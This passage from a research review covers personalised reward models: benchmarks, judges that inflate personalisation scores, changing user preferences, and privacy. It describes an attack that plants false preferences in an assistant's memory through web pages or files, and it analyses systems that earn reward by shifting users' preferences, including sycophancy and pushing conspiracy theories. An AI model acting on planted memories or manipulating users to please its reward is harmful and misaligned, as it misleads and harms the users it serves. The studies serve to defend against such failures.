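The researchers' strongest evidence comes from Pref-LaMP, a dataset they built from scientific abstracts and their authors' titles. The language model writes a title for each abstract, which is scored by its word overlap with the real title (ROUGE-1, here from 0 to 100). The users are 126 real researchers who were not in the training data.

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B model | ROUGE-1, 3B model | ROUGE-1, 7B model |
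|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or reward | – | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 85.0% | 35.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward and LoRe differed by almost 20 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. The alternating version of LoRe, which updates the weights and the base rewards in turn, was as accurate as the pooled reward and produced worse titles on average, though its results varied widely between training runs. Across all methods, reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 were slightly negatively correlated, with τ between −0.15 and −0.11.

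With a 1.5B language model, the pooled reward, LoRe and a third method had the same ROUGE-1 score to two decimal places, 45.47. This suggests that the system chose nearly the same words whichever reward it used, as in the example with λ = 1. If so, these rewards had little influence on the text, and the experiment can't show which would work better with more influence.

Putting the researcher's own past abstracts and titles in the prompt worked best in models with at least 3 billion parameters, but did worse than the pooled reward in smaller ones. This fits the earlier finding that small models make poor use of examples. Similar examples also did better than random ones by the same researcher, scoring 48.9 against 47.4 in the 7B model. Some of the gain may come from the model learning what titles in the field look like. Giving it another researcher's papers on the same topic would show how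 much of the gain comes from personalisation.

Another weakness of Pref-LaMP as a test of personal taste is that the rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar topic. A model can usually reject it by checking whether it fits the abstract, which helps to explain how a pooled model reached 85%. The overlap score also favours titles that resemble the one the researcher wrote, though the researcher might prefer a different one.

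Rezk and colleagues also demonstrate a flaw in the common practice of evaluating guided text with the same reward model that guided it. The pooled reward model scored its guided text higher than unguided text 99.9% of the time. Another pooled method's reward model did so at least 99.8% of the time, although its guided titles overlapped less with the real ones than unguided titles did at three of the four model sizes. This evaluation can't detect the reward model's errors, because the decoding has already searched for text that the model scores highly.

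### A benchmark meant to predict better answers

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It uses 2,830 real questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid satisfying it. Human annotators then rated how well each answer met the user's criteria. The answers written to satisfy the list averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and the others averaged about 1.5.

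The researchers say that the two answers in each pair differ only in how well they suit the user. Their own ratings also show a smaller difference in general quality, with helpfulness at 4.9–5.0 for the chosen answers and 4.3–4.6 for the rejected ones. This may be one reason why reward models given no information about the user picked the right answer in up to 76% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer in 98–99% of pairs when its prompt included the user's criteria, so the pairs are clear enough for a model that has this information.

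Ma and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts better answers by using six general reward models to improve a half-billion-parameter policy, through both best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. A larger language model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 against each user's criteria. Without a reward model, the policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
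|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The benchmark ranked the best reward model first, but the model it ranked last came a close second in both tests. Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two random rankings of six models would agree at least this well about 33% and 25% of the time, respectively. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy is precise because it is calculated from hundreds of pairs, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

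Their highest figure is 0.93 on NDCG, a measure that gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking. With six models, any ranking that puts the right one first scores about 0.90 or more, even if the other five are in reverse order. A random ranking puts the right model first one time in six.

The two papers draw opposite conclusions from correlations of about the same size. Rezk and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.09 to 0.43 between reward accuracy and policy accuracy, and called them weak. Ma and colleagues write that their benchmark correlates strongly with output quality. Accuracies on the personalised Arena and PRISM data correlated less with the same quality scores, at only 0.03 to 0.14. But the final test used the questions and criteria from Ma and colleagues' benchmark, which gave that benchmark an advantage.

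The experiments also differ in almost every other respect:

| | Rezk and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Titles for scientific abstracts | Answers to personal questions |
| Reward models | Personalised and pooled | Six general ones, with no information about the user |
| Use of the reward | Choosing each word | Choosing among 16 answers, or training the policy |
| Measure of quality | Overlap with the user's own title | A language model's check against the user's criteria |

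Rezk and colleagues' result is a good reason not to choose a reward model for guided decoding by accuracy alone. It doesn't show that accuracy is useless for best-of-n selection, where the reward model scores complete answers, as it was trained to do. Ma and colleagues tested best-of-n selection, but none of their six models was personalised, so their result at most supports using the benchmark to find the best general reward model for questions like these. Neither paper shows that making a personalised reward model more accurate gives its users better answers.

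### Why a few errors can matter so much

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but selection and training favour the responses that a reward model overrates. Suppose that 1% of a policy's drafts contain some flaw, such as an irrelevant compliment, and that the reward model always scores these drafts highest. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed draft, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most two percentage points. With best-of-16 selection, though, the user sees a flawed answer whenever at least one draft is flawed, which happens 15% of the time. With 100 drafts, this rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning can even teach the policy to include the flaw in every answer.

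Something like this may have happened in Ma and colleagues' experiment. All six reward models improved the policy with best-of-16 selection, but training with two of them made it worse. The researchers had turned off the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this. The six models might rank differently with the penalty on.

### Automatic judges and human readers

Many studies use a language model to judge whether an answer suits the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared such judges with people. The study took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and followed the steps an assistant might take to personalise an answer.

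The first step was to infer facts and preferences from a user's past conversations. Annotators found problems with these inferences 22 percentage points more often when the conversations were real than when they were synthetic. The most common error was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French.

People and language models selected which of a user's attributes should affect the answer to a new prompt. People selected about 20% of the attributes and the models selected 40–60%, so people judged most of the models' selections irrelevant. Training a small model on the human judgements raised the share of its selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%.

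Finally, five language models wrote answers using only the attributes that people had judged relevant. Three annotators compared these with generic answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher ratings favoured the personalised answer. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. The same five models then acted as judges:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the human average |
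|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every judge favoured personalised answers more than people did. Llama's ratings were the most inflated, although they also correlated most strongly with the human ratings. A judge can therefore rank answers fairly well and still greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalisation.

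The correlations look low, but the annotators did not agree much with each other either. The average correlation between two of them was 0.33. At that level of agreement, a fourth annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best of the five judges are not far below 0.44, but the weaker ones are. Newer models may do better.

Some judges seem to reward the appearance of personalisation. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a user's attribute, for example with "given your interest in machine learning". People were almost indifferent to such phrases, and Claude gave lower ratings to answers that included them. Models that used these phrases more in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges, though this pattern comes from only five models.

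*APM* (2026) includes a more extreme test, in which the researchers told a language model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about anyone. A judge's rating for personalisation rose from about 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10. When the judge had a user profile to check the answers against, the rating still rose by 12% with one kind of profile and 120% with another.

Judges can also miss a lack of personalisation. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two human annotators recognised 94.4% of the answers that failed to use relevant information about the user, while the best automatic evaluator recognised 63.9%. The automatic evaluators labelled 26.6% of such answers as too personalised.

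Judges in other studies agreed with people much more often. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. Ma and colleagues' judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of pairs. These comparisons were probably easier. Each of Ma and colleagues' pairs contained one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them, and the other study included answers from models before and after training on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared two reasonable answers that often differed only slightly, which is closer to the decision a developer faces when improving a service that already works.

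A reward model trained on the human ratings still correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single judge may be the wrong goal, since people disagree about what makes a personalised answer good. Their annotators were also rating answers meant for strangers. The 28 volunteers in Shenfeld and colleagues' study judged answers tailored to their own choices, which is more direct evidence than any automatic judge can provide.

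## What happens when a user's preferences change?

Suppose a user who has chosen long answers for months starts choosing short ones. At least five different things could explain this, and they call for different responses:

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | The user has become a manager and no longer needs the detail | Replace the old preference |
| Change of context | The user wants short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk | Keep both, with a note of when each applies |
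| Noise | The user was tired, or the answers were about equally good | Keep the old preference |
| Influence by the system | Weeks of short answers have changed the user's taste | Disputed |
| Planted evidence | Someone else put a false statement into the user's record | Reject it |

A reward model that weights all past choices equally treats any change in the user's preferences as noise. If the user chose long answers 100 times and then short ones 100 times, the model would estimate no preference about length.

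### How often people contradict themselves

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that participants would not recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

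When participants saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. At the 20% rate, a person's two answers to the same pair would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and no model could predict more than 80% of the answers.

If this were all noise, a model's error rate would stay constant over time. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 least consistent participants, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the result narrowly missed significance in the fourth. The rise was smaller for everyone else. The way some people chose therefore seems to have changed within days, though growing carelessness would have a similar effect.

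The error rate of personal models was also 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for the 147 most consistent ones. This is weaker evidence that preferences changed, because inconsistent people are harder to predict even if their preferences stay the same.

Participants who were more consistent came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. They may have decided what mattered to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

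Judgements of chatbot answers can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had found one response much better.

### How often preferences really change

*HorizonBench* surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. In 17.5% of 470 cases, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this change may be noise, and counting such shifts among people whose plans fell through would show how much.

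*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 records of real users' engagement with particular topics over time. Interest persisted in 77% of them and faded in 13%. Sudden bursts of interest were harder to interpret because they could reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. Engagement with a topic is only a rough guide to which answers someone prefers, but both datasets suggest that most preferences last for weeks and a substantial minority do not.

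### Outdated preferences in long histories

The HorizonBench test uses simulated users, so the correct answer is known. A program first sets a user's preferences and life events. Each event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. Language models then write six months' worth of conversations to match. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference at the time, although later conversations may reveal it.

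For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive and starts wanting direct advice. She later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. When a question involves a preference that has changed, one of the four wrong answers fits the old preference.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, whose histories average 163,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which can happen because the researchers had filtered the questions for difficulty.

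If errors were spread evenly, the outdated answer would account for 25% of them. It accounted for 29.2% on average, and for more than 25% with every model. Accuracy was also 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. These effects are consistent but small. A model that gets 75% of questions wrong would give about three more outdated answers per 100 questions than if its errors were spread evenly, so most errors have some other cause.

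The researchers also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| Information given to the model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Finding the right conversations was therefore not the main difficulty. The models struggled to infer what the event implied. GPT-6 Astra also got half the questions wrong even when the user stated the change. People could usually make the inference. When shown the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. But their task was easier because they chose between descriptions of preferences instead of full answers.

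Searching the history for relevant passages by keyword lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the event less often than a random draw would. A conversation about a promotion, for example, may share no words with a question about being liked. Accuracy was 42.8% when the model received only the ten most recent turns.

### Giving old choices less weight

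The simplest remedy is to make each choice count for less as it ages. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities to define the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y).

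Their non-stationary version multiplies each pair's usual loss by a factor that shrinks with age:

loss = −Σ γ^age × log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The same weights would work for a personalised reward model.

If γ = 0.95 and age counts the user's later choices, the latest choice has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and so on. However long the history, the weights can't add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A lower factor adapts faster but leaves less data:

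| Factor per choice | Maximum total weight | Standard error of an estimated 70% preference | New choices needed to outweigh a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 points | 69 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7 points | 14 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 15 points | 4 |

With a factor of 0.95, the estimate is as precise as a plain average of 39 choices, because the older choices still contribute a little. With 0.80, it is as precise as a plain average of nine.

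Son and colleagues divide the error in the same way, into a part from having limited data and a part from tracking a moving target. In their theory, the factor should be

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)),

where B limits how much the preferences change in total, d is the number of parameters and T the number of time steps. A service would have to know B in advance, which is unrealistic for a new user. Change also makes data less valuable. If B stays fixed, halving their bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for fixed preferences.

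The experiments simulated changes in preferences. In one, the preferred answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method scored above 60% on current preferences, while ordinary DPO scored about 55%. The gap reached 20 points when most preferences reversed suddenly and late, and the methods did equally well when nothing changed.

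These results are weak evidence about individual users because the factor of 0.95 was applied to each time step, not to each choice. One experiment spread 10,000 pairs over 100 steps, so their weights added up to about 2,000. If the factor were applied to each of one person's choices, the weights would add up to at most 20.

Discounting also treats every old preference as equally doubtful. Someone who wants detailed help with a tax return each spring would have to teach the system again every year. Using the same discount factor for all users has a similar problem, because only some users' preferences will have changed. *PEARL* (2026) aims to forget selectively. In a simulation where three quarters of users gradually reversed their preferences, it finished 3.6 points ahead of a method that always acted on its current best estimate.

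### Deciding when to update

Updating after every hint can wear away a preference that hasn't changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, show this with the logarithm of the odds between two possible preferences:

new log-odds = old log-odds + g × (evidence from the latest message),

where g sets how far the system updates. Suppose a system is 95% sure that a user prefers long answers to short ones, which is a log-odds of 2.94. If g = 1 and each passing request for brevity subtracts 0.5, six requests bring the probability down to 49%, unless other messages support the old preference in the meantime.

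The CORE method commits new evidence to the user's record, defers it until its meaning is clearer, or ignores it. Only committed evidence gets a g above zero. A method can update when the user's preferences haven't changed, or ignore a real change, so a good test needs both users whose preferences change and users whose preferences don't. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore gives about 10% of its simulated users no preference changes.

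Asking before acting, as in the cold-start methods, can miss changes because a system that feels no uncertainty has no reason to ask. If its notes record that a user likes Coke, it will bring Coke even after the user has switched to Sprite. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine questions with corrections:

1. The system looks up its notes about the user and asks a question if they don't settle what to do.
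2. It acts.
3. If the user objects, it revises the relevant note or adds a new one.

When a system's notes about a user seem to determine the right action for every task, learning from corrections provably limits the expected number of mistakes to roughly the number of times the user's preferences change. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can keep growing as the system does more tasks. The proof assumes that one correction reveals the right action and that the system then updates fully.

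The experiments tested the method on simulated users of a household robot and a shopping assistant. Each system learned a user's preferences and was tested without feedback, then repeated both stages after the preferences changed.

| Feedback during learning | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
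| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot test, the system that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no notes. But in the shopping test it scored twice as high as the system without notes, so asking questions can sometimes reveal a change. The second robot test also seems to have been easier, since even the system without notes improved. The old notes may therefore have done some lasting damage that the steady scores of about 68% with corrections don't show.

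When a user corrects the system in words, they can also reveal a change of context. If the user says "I prefer tea when I am sleepy", the system can keep the general preference for Coke. But these simulated users responded to mistakes as instructed, whereas real people may fix the problem themselves or stop using the system.

### Telling a real change from planted evidence

An assistant that remembers its users may also read web pages, shared files and the output of other programs. Someone who controls one of these sources could insert a false preference into a user's record. This is easy if the assistant trusts the most recent statement, whatever its source. Trusting only statements from the user is safer, but the assistant would then reject genuine changes that arrive indirectly. It could also still be misled, because a user may unknowingly pass on text that someone else wrote.

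Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, proved a limit for any rule that considers only a statement's source and how recently the user confirmed the old preference. Against the worst attacker,

share of false changes accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different real and false changes look on those two features. If δ = 0.2, a rule that accepts 90% of real changes must also accept at least 70% of false ones.

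CAPTURE compares a new statement with the user's whole history. It can keep the old preference, replace it, add a new one or limit a preference to a particular context. It can also ask the user, or set a doubtful statement aside so that it has no effect unless later evidence supports it. Different kinds of preference fade at different speeds. Before a learned adjustment, a lasting preference keeps 93% of its strength after a week without confirmation, a contextual one 50% and a temporary one 3%.

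On 480 synthetic conversations, CAPTURE followed 83.5% of real preference changes, and planted evidence succeeded 11.5% of the time. Trusting recent statements followed slightly more real changes (85.7%), but planted evidence succeeded 51.6% of the time. Filtering by source was worse than CAPTURE on both measures, at 74.1% and 20.0%. A simpler model trained on the same labelled examples reached 82.1% and 15.9%, so most of the improvement came from the training data.

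CAPTURE's security advantage disappeared when the attacker adapted to the defence. Planted evidence then succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the source filter, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers also replayed the histories of 40 real people with false evidence added. CAPTURE again did better than the strongest simple rule, but whenever it asked a question, it received the person's stored answer, which was always correct.

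### When changing the user scores better than serving the user

A system can also cause the change itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, the world is in state s and the user in a state of mind θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, and two things follow:

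- The next states of the world and the user come from the probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the action can change the user.
- The action receives a reward R_θ(s, a, s′), which depends on the user's state of mind.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100, but seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates each at +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time. Showing conspiracy theories for ten steps scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system does best by changing Bob's preferences. The same ten steps score −1,000 by his original preferences.

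The change brings a benefit only after the second step, so one possible remedy is to train systems to consider only the immediate future. That would prevent this kind of influence but encourage others. For example, clickbait attracts attention immediately but loses users' trust over time, so only a system that considers later effects has a reason to avoid it.

Discounting old choices doesn't help Bob either, because his recent choices all favour conspiracy theories. A system that tracks them closely will adopt his new preference as quickly as it would a spontaneous one. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the user's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A randomised trial could estimate the average influence on a group, but not the influence on one person.

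A system can also hold back a change that would otherwise have happened. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant whose picture of the user, M, is a moving average of the user's values, V:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V.

At each step, the assistant pulls the user towards this picture by α × (M − V), while experience pulls the user towards values that suit current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady rate, and we ignore random variation and other people's influence, the equations imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind current conditions by 1 + α/λ. With λ = 0.05 (equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95) and α = 0.1, the user lags three times as far behind as they would without the assistant.

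Nobody has measured α for personal assistants, but experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues show that AI can change people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome influence like that in the second study, so a ban on all influence would be too broad.

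### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a serious objection to each:

| Standard | What the system tries to satisfy | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The user's preferences at each step | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Past | The user's preferences at the start | Can hold users to views they have since rejected |
| Future | The user's preferences at the end | Permits any influence that the user ends up approving |
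| Undisturbed | Preferences the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on that path |
| Present, without influence | Present preferences, with no effect on how they develop | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Immediate | Present preferences, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Reflective | One privileged version, such as the user free of bias | Someone has to choose that version |
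| No version worse off | Every version of the user must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |

Standard RLHF resembles judging a response by the preferences the user has afterwards, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. This is one way RLHF can lead to sycophancy.

Following a user's past preferences can also lead a system to change the user, even though this standard seems safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

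Another option is to average over the different versions of a person. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people should decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. In Bob's case, ten steps of conspiracy theories score −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his later ones, so the choice between doing nothing and changing him depends entirely on which version of Bob gets more weight.

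People sometimes say in advance which of their preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Unlike a record of her meals, her first request gives the assistant a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't settle whether she may change her mind. The formalism can't express such a request directly, because its rewards score what happens under a given state of mind, not the change from one to another.

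## Can user preferences be learned without exposing them?

A system that keeps up with a user's preferences has to keep evidence of them, and this evidence can reveal things that the user never meant to share. Someone who regularly chooses low-sugar recipes may have diabetes, and a choice between two answers about immigration may suggest how that person votes. The information takes several forms:

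| Form | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Conversations | Anything the user wrote, including details about other people |
| Choice labels | Opinions and tastes, even when the prompt and responses are public |
| User embeddings or weights | Traits that go along with the user's tastes, such as gender |
| Written personas | The system's conclusions about the user, in plain words |
| Responses | Facts about the user that would explain the response |

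*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) separates what a system infers about a user from what other people can learn from its output. Inferring preferences isn't necessarily a privacy violation, since personalisation depends on it, but the system's responses can reveal those inferences to other people.

### What attacks have recovered

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that reply to other people on a user's behalf, for example to book a hotel. Each of the 950 test cases combined an invented persona, records that pointed to one sensitive attribute (such as an illness, a religion or money trouble) and a routine task that didn't require those records. A separate language model read only the incoming message and the reply, then made three guesses about the user. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies led to a correct guess. The researchers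 then subtracted from the leak rate the rate of correct guesses when the assistant had no sensitive records.

With instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guesser could sometimes still infer it. In one example, a request for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast pointed to diabetes without mentioning it. The instructions lowered the rate of correct inference from 40.8% to 25.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 26.1% to 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 19.4% to 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They reduced the share of replies that met all the user's necessary requirements by less than one percentage point, so a lot of the leakage was unnecessary.

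A compact profile can still expose a user's preferences, even when it replaces their full history. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied an outsider who can only send ordinary requests to someone's assistant and observe its choices. By comparing choices across tasks, their attack scored more than six times as high as the best earlier attack at recovering the hidden profile's contents. The stronger defences made the assistant harder to attack but also less useful to its owner. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) showed that a stored memory can leave detectable statistical traces even in a reply that never discusses it.

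User embeddings and training data can also leak private information. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) describes attacks on recommender systems, which often represent users as embeddings too. Some attacks inferred private attributes from the embeddings, and one inferred users' gender from their ratings, using data from a small group who had disclosed their gender.

Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, ran such attacks on policies trained with preference pairs. They measured success by the chance that a real training example scores higher than an unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Mistral 7B and pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, the attacks scored 0.93 against DPO and 0.52 against a policy trained through a separate reward model. For film reviews, the figures were 0.56 and 0.51.

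The attack targeted only the policy, so it doesn't show that reward models are safe. They may be more exposed, because developers fit them directly to the preference pairs, as DPO does with the policy. Feng and colleagues' theory also implies that the risk grows as the training set shrinks, which is a concern for parameters fitted to one person's ten choices. The closest test may be one on soft prompts, which are short lists of trained numbers that steer a language model. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) measured an attack success rate of 0.56 on the same scale, which fell to 0.53 with added noise. None of these studies tested an attack on a personalised reward model, so it remains unclear how much one would reveal.

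### Leaving the choices on the device

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting anyone's data. A server sends the current model to some users' devices (the clients). Each device trains it for a few steps on its own user's choices and sends back the new parameters. The server averages these to make the next version.

The returned parameters can still reveal the user's choices. In the earlier example of reward factorisation, choosing A and choosing B would move the user's weights in opposite directions. Anyone who knows the two responses and sees the update can tell which one the user chose. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that DPO has the same weakness, because swapping the labels on a pair reverses the direction of its update. Individual choices are harder to infer from an update that combines many pairs,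 but a user who has made only ten choices has few pairs to combine.

Federated training can produce a surprisingly good starting point for personal reward models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 users in four equal groups. The groups differed in whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level answers, and humorous or serious ones. Each user then adapted a starting model to their own choices:

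| Starting model | Accuracy before adaptation | After ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained centrally on everyone's choices | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| A separate central model for each group | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| One federated model | 50.4% | 93.5% |

The federated model started at chance and overtook models that had been trained centrally for the right group. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that users with opposite tastes agree on which answer is more humorous and disagree only on which is better, so averaging their models strengthens what they agree on and cancels the rest. On the pairs it ranked wrongly, the federated model's average reward gap was −2.3, compared with −12.4 for the group models and −15.8 for the pooled one. Smaller gaps are much easier to reverse in a few steps.

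The lead over the group models is less certain than the recovery from chance-level performance. When federated training was doubled, the lead after ten local steps was only 0.3 points. Each simulated user also had about 1,200 preference pairs for training, far more than most real users would supply.

Training was slower when the groups differed in size. When two groups had 15 users each and the others had five, the federated model had reached only 62% accuracy after ten local steps. The researchers' group-debiased method, FedGD, identifies the groups during training and samples them equally often, which raised accuracy to 92%. Ordinary federated learning reached 91% with twice as much training.

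Gains were much smaller for 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries. After 240 local steps, accuracy was 64.4% with FedGD, 63.0% with ordinary federated learning and 61.0% with one central model. The 1.4-point gap between the two federated methods could easily be chance. With a larger language model, FedGD reached 72.4% and ordinary federated learning 71.5%, while users who trained alone reached 67.7%, so sharing a starting model helped.

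*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts variational preference learning, which infers a user embedding from past choices, for federated learning. The embeddings are likely to collapse because each device has little data. To prevent this, the training objective compares each user's distribution with a mixture of other users' distributions instead of a standard normal one. Each device learns how much weight to give each of those users, and a second loss pushes apart the embeddings of users with different preferences.

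In the experiment, half the simulated users had real labels for helpfulness only, and the other half had real labels for harmlessness only. With 100 users, GPT-4o judged the resulting policy's answers more helpful than an unchanged model's in 60% of comparisons and more harmless in 92%. The corresponding figures were 53% and 80% for a direct federated version of variational preference learning, and 43% and 76% for the better of two unpersonalised methods.

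In the published formula, a user's embedding changes the prediction by an amount that depends on whether a response comes first or second, but not on its content. A fixed embedding therefore can't express a preference for harmless answers, so the working system may differ from the formula.

The two methods expose different information about users. In FedGD, the final adaptation runs on the device, but the server receives each participant's updated model and has access to that person's preference group. In Koo and colleagues' method, every participating device sends the server the mean and variance of its user's embedding. The server uses these statistics to group users, forwards the statistics to other devices and later uses them to train the final policy. As described, neither method adds noise to what devices send, so neither sets a formal limit on what an observer could learn.

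### Protecting one choice or one person

Differential privacy sets such a limit. It considers any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set S of possible outputs. A program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. When δ = 0, seeing the output can change an attacker's odds by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure of something can become at most 73% sure.

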